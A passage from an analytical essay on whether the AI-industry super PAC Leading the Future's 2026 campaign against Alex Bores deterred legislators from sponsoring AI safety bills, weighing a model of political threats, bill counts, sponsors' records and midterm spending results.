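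Since mA and mB have opposite signs, an extra dollar for B hurts A as much as losing a dollar would. The group can therefore win A's support either by paying A or by threatening to pay B. In Chamon and Kaplan's example, a group pays the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses to help. Refusing would hurt her as much as losing $12,000, so she offers as much support as a $12,000 gift would have bought. The weaker candidate knows that if he refuses, his rival will get $10,000 instead of $2,000, so he offers $8,000 worth, and the group gets a total of $20,000 worth of support for $2,000.

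A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill faces a similar choice. Most voters favour regulating AI, so dropping the bill would lose some votes, but not many if voters rank AI as a low priority, as the Blue Rose Research survey suggests. A threat should work best on this kind of issue, where the public agrees with the legislator but isn't paying much attention.

Chamon and Kaplan's model covers contributions to candidates, which the law caps, and they conclude that lower caps weaken threats. Super PAC spending has no cap. If a legislator thought there was a 1-in-50 chance of facing a campaign the size of the one against Bores, the expected hostile spending would be about $160,000, a large sum in most state legislative races.

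The model also fits the Bores case less well because its candidates believe the threat from the start, so the group never has to punish anyone. Leading the Future attacked Bores after his bill had passed, too late to stop it. Apart from keeping him out of Congress, the network could mainly gain by making other politicians take its next threat seriously, which the model doesn't cover.

Chamon and Kaplan tested their predictions on contributions in US House elections from 1984 to 1990. As they expected, committees that gave to both parties very rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, and they gave mostly to candidates who went on to win easily. This supports the model's account of actual contributions, but it is only indirect evidence about threats, which nobody has to report to the Federal Election Commission.

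### Counting bills

If Leading the Future's warning worked, legislators might have introduced fewer AI safety bills, withdrawn support from existing ones, written weaker ones, or avoided the subject while campaigning. The number of bills seems the easiest to check.

*Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) reports that MultiState tracked nearly 1,100 AI bills across the fifty states in 2025. The count includes bills on subjects such as deepfakes and companion chatbots as well as frontier models, and only California and New York passed frontier-model bills that year. The count dates from September 2025, seven weeks before Leading the Future named Bores. Most state legislatures do most of their work in the first half of the year, so the 2026 sessions were the first in which legislators could have reacted to the attack on him.

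A count of only frontier-model bills in both years would be more useful but still hard to interpret. Even if the number had doubled from 10 to 20, it might have reached 30 without the super PAC, because legislators in 2026 had two enacted laws to copy and voters who were increasingly worried about AI. A fall would be just as hard to interpret, because President Trump issued his order against state AI laws about three weeks after the attack on Bores began.

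Comparing Leading the Future's first four states with the other 46 wouldn't help much either. The group presumably chose those four because it expected important fights there, and legislators in the other states could read about Bores too.

### Sponsors who carried on

Gounardes, the RAISE Act's other sponsor, wasn't visibly deterred. On 15 May 2026, while Think Big was spending heavily against Bores, he introduced his bill to restore some of what Hochul had cut from the act. He may have felt safer than Bores, because Leading the Future targeted Bores as a candidate for Congress, not as a member of the Assembly.

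Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House of Representatives, and Monique Priestley, a Democratic legislator in Vermont, were leading a national task force on state AI policy in September 2025. Before anyone attacked Bores, they responded to the new super PACs with a joint statement that America would win on AI "by earning public trust, not by steamrolling statehouses", Jenkins reported.

Early in 2026 the White House pressed Fiefia to drop his AI transparency bill. He spoke publicly about the pressure and made the money from AI super PACs and technology billionaires an issue in his campaign for the state Senate. Axios reported that he won the seat on 23 June, the night Bores lost, but Utah held primaries that day, so he had presumably won only the Republican nomination. "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't," he said. The article doesn't report what became of his bill.

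Two better-known sponsors won seats in the US House in November 2026. Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Manny Rutinel championed AI laws in the Colorado legislature and made them central to his campaign, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. In June, Brad Carson of Public First told Politico that his side would welcome a fight with Leading the Future over Rutinel's race. Citation Needed's figures for Leading the Future's network show spending against only one candidate, Bores.

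These victories show that a candidate can run on a record of regulating AI and win, though Wiener and Rutinel ran as Democrats in a very good year for Democrats. They aren't strong evidence that legislators are still willing to write new laws, because Colorado passed its main AI law in 2024 and California's legislature had finished SB 53 before Leading the Future named its first target. The bills that Gounardes and Fiefia were pushing in 2026 are better evidence of that.

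All four were already known for this issue, though, and had more to lose by abandoning it than a newcomer would by never taking it up. If the threat deterred anyone, it was probably legislators who hadn't yet publicly taken up the issue.

### Signs of retreat

Bores made the most specific allegation of retreat a week before the primary, when he wrote that "Democratic leadership has already told competitive candidates to steer clear of talking about AI". He named no leader and quoted no document. The claim is plausible, since party strategists often tell candidates in close races to avoid subjects that divide donors. Even if it is true, party leaders might have given the advice because polls showed that voters cared more about prices than about AI, rather than because they feared a super PAC.

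Many Democrats didn't follow any such advice in the autumn. Dozens won in November after running on platforms hostile to the technology industry, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Most of the report's examples involved data centres, which voters blame for higher electricity bills, and the risk to jobs. A candidate can campaign against a data centre without mentioning safety plans for frontier models, so some of these Democrats may have said nothing about the RAISE Act's subject. Jon Ossoff, who won re-election to the Senate in Georgia, was one exception. In his victory speech, he attacked "tech titans" for building bunkers while warning that their own technology could cause human extinction.

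Campaigning against data centres didn't always work either. Karianne Lisonbee, a Utah state legislator, lost a primary challenge to Representative Blake Moore in which she made a proposed data centre a central issue.

Little happened in Congress. Kovacevich told WYSU that there seemed to be "little energy being spent on actually writing those standards" before the midterms. This is consistent with Leading the Future having deterred legislators, but Congress had also stalled on nearly everything else, and it had failed to pass AI legislation before the group existed.

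Legislators could also retreat by accepting the industry's preferred kind of regulation. In May 2026 Leading the Future endorsed three Democrats who had all said that AI needed regulating, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A politician could keep calling for AI rules and still give the network what it wanted most by agreeing to override state laws. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom the network's Democratic arm supported with nearly $600,000, said after the election that he had concerns about AI but stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness" in federal legislation. No published evidence shows that he held a different view before the network supported him.

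Hochul's rewriting of the RAISE Act is still the most plausible case of a politician retreating, but the only evidence that she feared the super PAC is one anonymous source's guess.

No legislator appears to have said publicly that Leading the Future made them drop a bill. Few politicians would admit to it, so the lack of such statements doesn't show that it hasn't happened. A legislator who decides against an AI bill usually does so before it has a number or a vote, and often before it has been drafted. They may choose to work on housing instead, and might not be sure afterwards how much the super PAC influenced them. Interviews and leaked emails could uncover a few such cases, but reporters would need to know whom to ask.

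Researchers could get better evidence from an anonymous survey. They could give a random half of state legislators an account of what happened to Bores, then ask all of them how willing they would be to sponsor an AI safety bill. Any difference between the two groups would be due to the account. The survey would still measure what legislators say rather than what they do in session, and it would show little effect among those who already knew the story. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

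### Other influences on the same legislators

Even if legislators were shown to have retreated, Leading the Future wouldn't necessarily have been the cause. State legislators were also hearing from the White House, sometimes directly, as Fiefia did. The president, a fellow Republican, opposed his bill, which was probably a more serious threat to a Utah Republican than an advertising campaign. By June the White House was taking more interest in regulating frontier models itself, according to Politico, and OpenAI had begun supporting stricter safety measures in the states.

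Meta's money may have worried state legislators more than Leading the Future's. Meta set aside $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another focused on state races elsewhere, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Legislators with no plans to run for Congress had more reason to think about that $65 million. If they avoided AI bills because of it, outsiders could not tell whether Meta's money or the campaign against Bores had influenced them.

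Legislators also faced public opinion that favored more regulation. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in February and March 2026, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Gioino, 2026, *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*). In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of pro-AI spending. In Chamon and Kaplan's terms, voters were reacting worse to candidates who gave the industry what it wanted, so it would take a bigger threat to make a candidate do so.

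Public First tried to weaken the threat directly. Carson told NOTUS in early 2026 that he wanted candidates to stop fearing that "the Death Star" would destroy them for even discussing AI policy. In the model, money for a candidate cancels the same amount for her opponent, and Bores received more than twice as much support as Think Big spent attacking him. A sponsor who studied his race closely might have concluded that an attack from Leading the Future helped fundraising.

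But that sponsor couldn't have counted on help from Public First, which backed 17 congressional candidates, while thousands of state legislators could sponsor an AI bill. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts to Public First's non-profit for election work, although such gifts could free the non-profit's other money for that purpose.

Politicians' interest in Bores after his defeat also suggests that the attack hadn't made them unwilling to associate with him. In September he launched a non-profit called Who Decides, which had raised $10 million and planned to work through existing organisations in 11 battleground states. He told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, and 16 members of Congress within about a week, all of them Democrats. These are his own counts, and the 16 contacted him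 just after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a public warning about AI. They may have been reacting more to Coxon than to the Manhattan race.

### Whether the warning backfired

Within days of the primary, the two sides disagreed about what the result meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" but that politicians didn't seem to fear it much afterward. Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but "a strategic victory", because his side had shown how much money it could raise. Kovacevich said "you only need to spin when you don't succeed", dismissing this as an excuse.

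Calvin and Carson had an obvious interest in persuading legislators that the threat was empty, because it might lose its force if legislators believed them. Dean Ball's view is more interesting because he had advised the Trump White House on AI and was about to join OpenAI. He wrote that one could reasonably argue Leading the Future should have supported Bores. Lasher, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on building data centres, which could hurt the industry more than the RAISE Act would.

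The most useful evidence in the same article came from an anonymous source familiar with Leading the Future's strategy, who said the network was unlikely to run another negative campaign like the one against Bores. The network wouldn't say whether it planned to enter other competitive races. If the source was right, the network's threat to legislators would become much weaker, but only once they realised it was unlikely to repeat such a campaign.

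Its conduct after June fits the source's account. Two days after the primary, it announced $600,000 in support of Jay Feely, a Republican running for the House in Arizona, and most of its later activity was similar. Rogelberg quoted Kovacevich as saying it was hard to imagine another battle like the one in New York.

The attack on Bores also made it harder for the network to raise money. Brockman backed out of a planned gift of another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, according to NDTV Profit. The cancelled gift was about three times what Think Big had spent on defeating him. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. The network's own donors are therefore the clearest documented case of people changing their behaviour because of the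 Bores race.

### The November results

Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries in the 2026 cycle, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. About 30% of that went to Bores's race. The network reportedly thought its money did more in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and shape their approach to AI policy. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that it then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats.

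Sledge calculated from election filings that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races by late October. He and the campaign finance experts he interviewed thought this was because the industry had realised how unpopular it was. That is probably part of the reason, but a network seeking allies in both parties also has good reason to stay out of the races that decide which party controls Congress.

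The main exception was South Carolina, where one of the network's committees and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

NDTV Profit published these totals two days after the election, when two of the races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided.

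| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on the Bores race | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The $54 million is about $17 million more than the primary and general election sums combined. It may include spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, or money for advertisements that didn't back a candidate.

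The 85% success rate, compared with Public First's 59%, mostly reflects the choice of races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explained this using Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, which backed winners in 86 of its 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Small donations to candidates who would win anyway reward their loyalty and improve the committee's success rate.

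Sherrod Brown's defeat in Ohio in 2024 was Fairshake's best evidence of its influence, and it made a similar threat from the AI industry believable. In 2026 the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won. White also argued that these groups get much of their power in Congress from members' fear of them, and that they had lost a good deal of that power.

Leading the Future could still benefit from giving to candidates in safe seats. Chamon and Kaplan's model predicts this pattern for a group that cares about one policy and not about which party wins. The gifts keep the group on good terms with people who will vote on the policy, while its unspent money serves as a threat. Gratitude alone would produce the same pattern, so the filings don't show which explanation is right.

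The network has never publicly claimed that it scared anyone. Its statement on the night Bores lost didn't mention him. In November its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and advised any "failed candidate" who was serious about it to build a broad coalition, which seems to be a dig at Bores. Hunt was describing the votes needed to pass a law, but a group that mainly wants to stop or soften legislation needs far fewer allies than one trying to pass it. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a critic of the network, had said in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* that the spending was "absolutely working" and would pay off once the new Congress took office.

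Some of the politicians the network helped have already disappointed it. Donalds supported state AI regulation that the network's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids". Donalds backed state rules despite $2 million in friendly advertising, so the memory of a race in Manhattan probably wouldn't have stopped him either.

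Carson overstated the November results in calling them "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. Seven of Public First's 17 candidates lost, as did most Republicans supported by either AI network in the closest races. Party explains those defeats better than AI policy does. The votes on data centres are better evidence of public opinion because they did not involve candidates. Stan reported that voters rejected the centres in 40 of 41 local measures.

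Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News. It ended the 2026 cycle with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.
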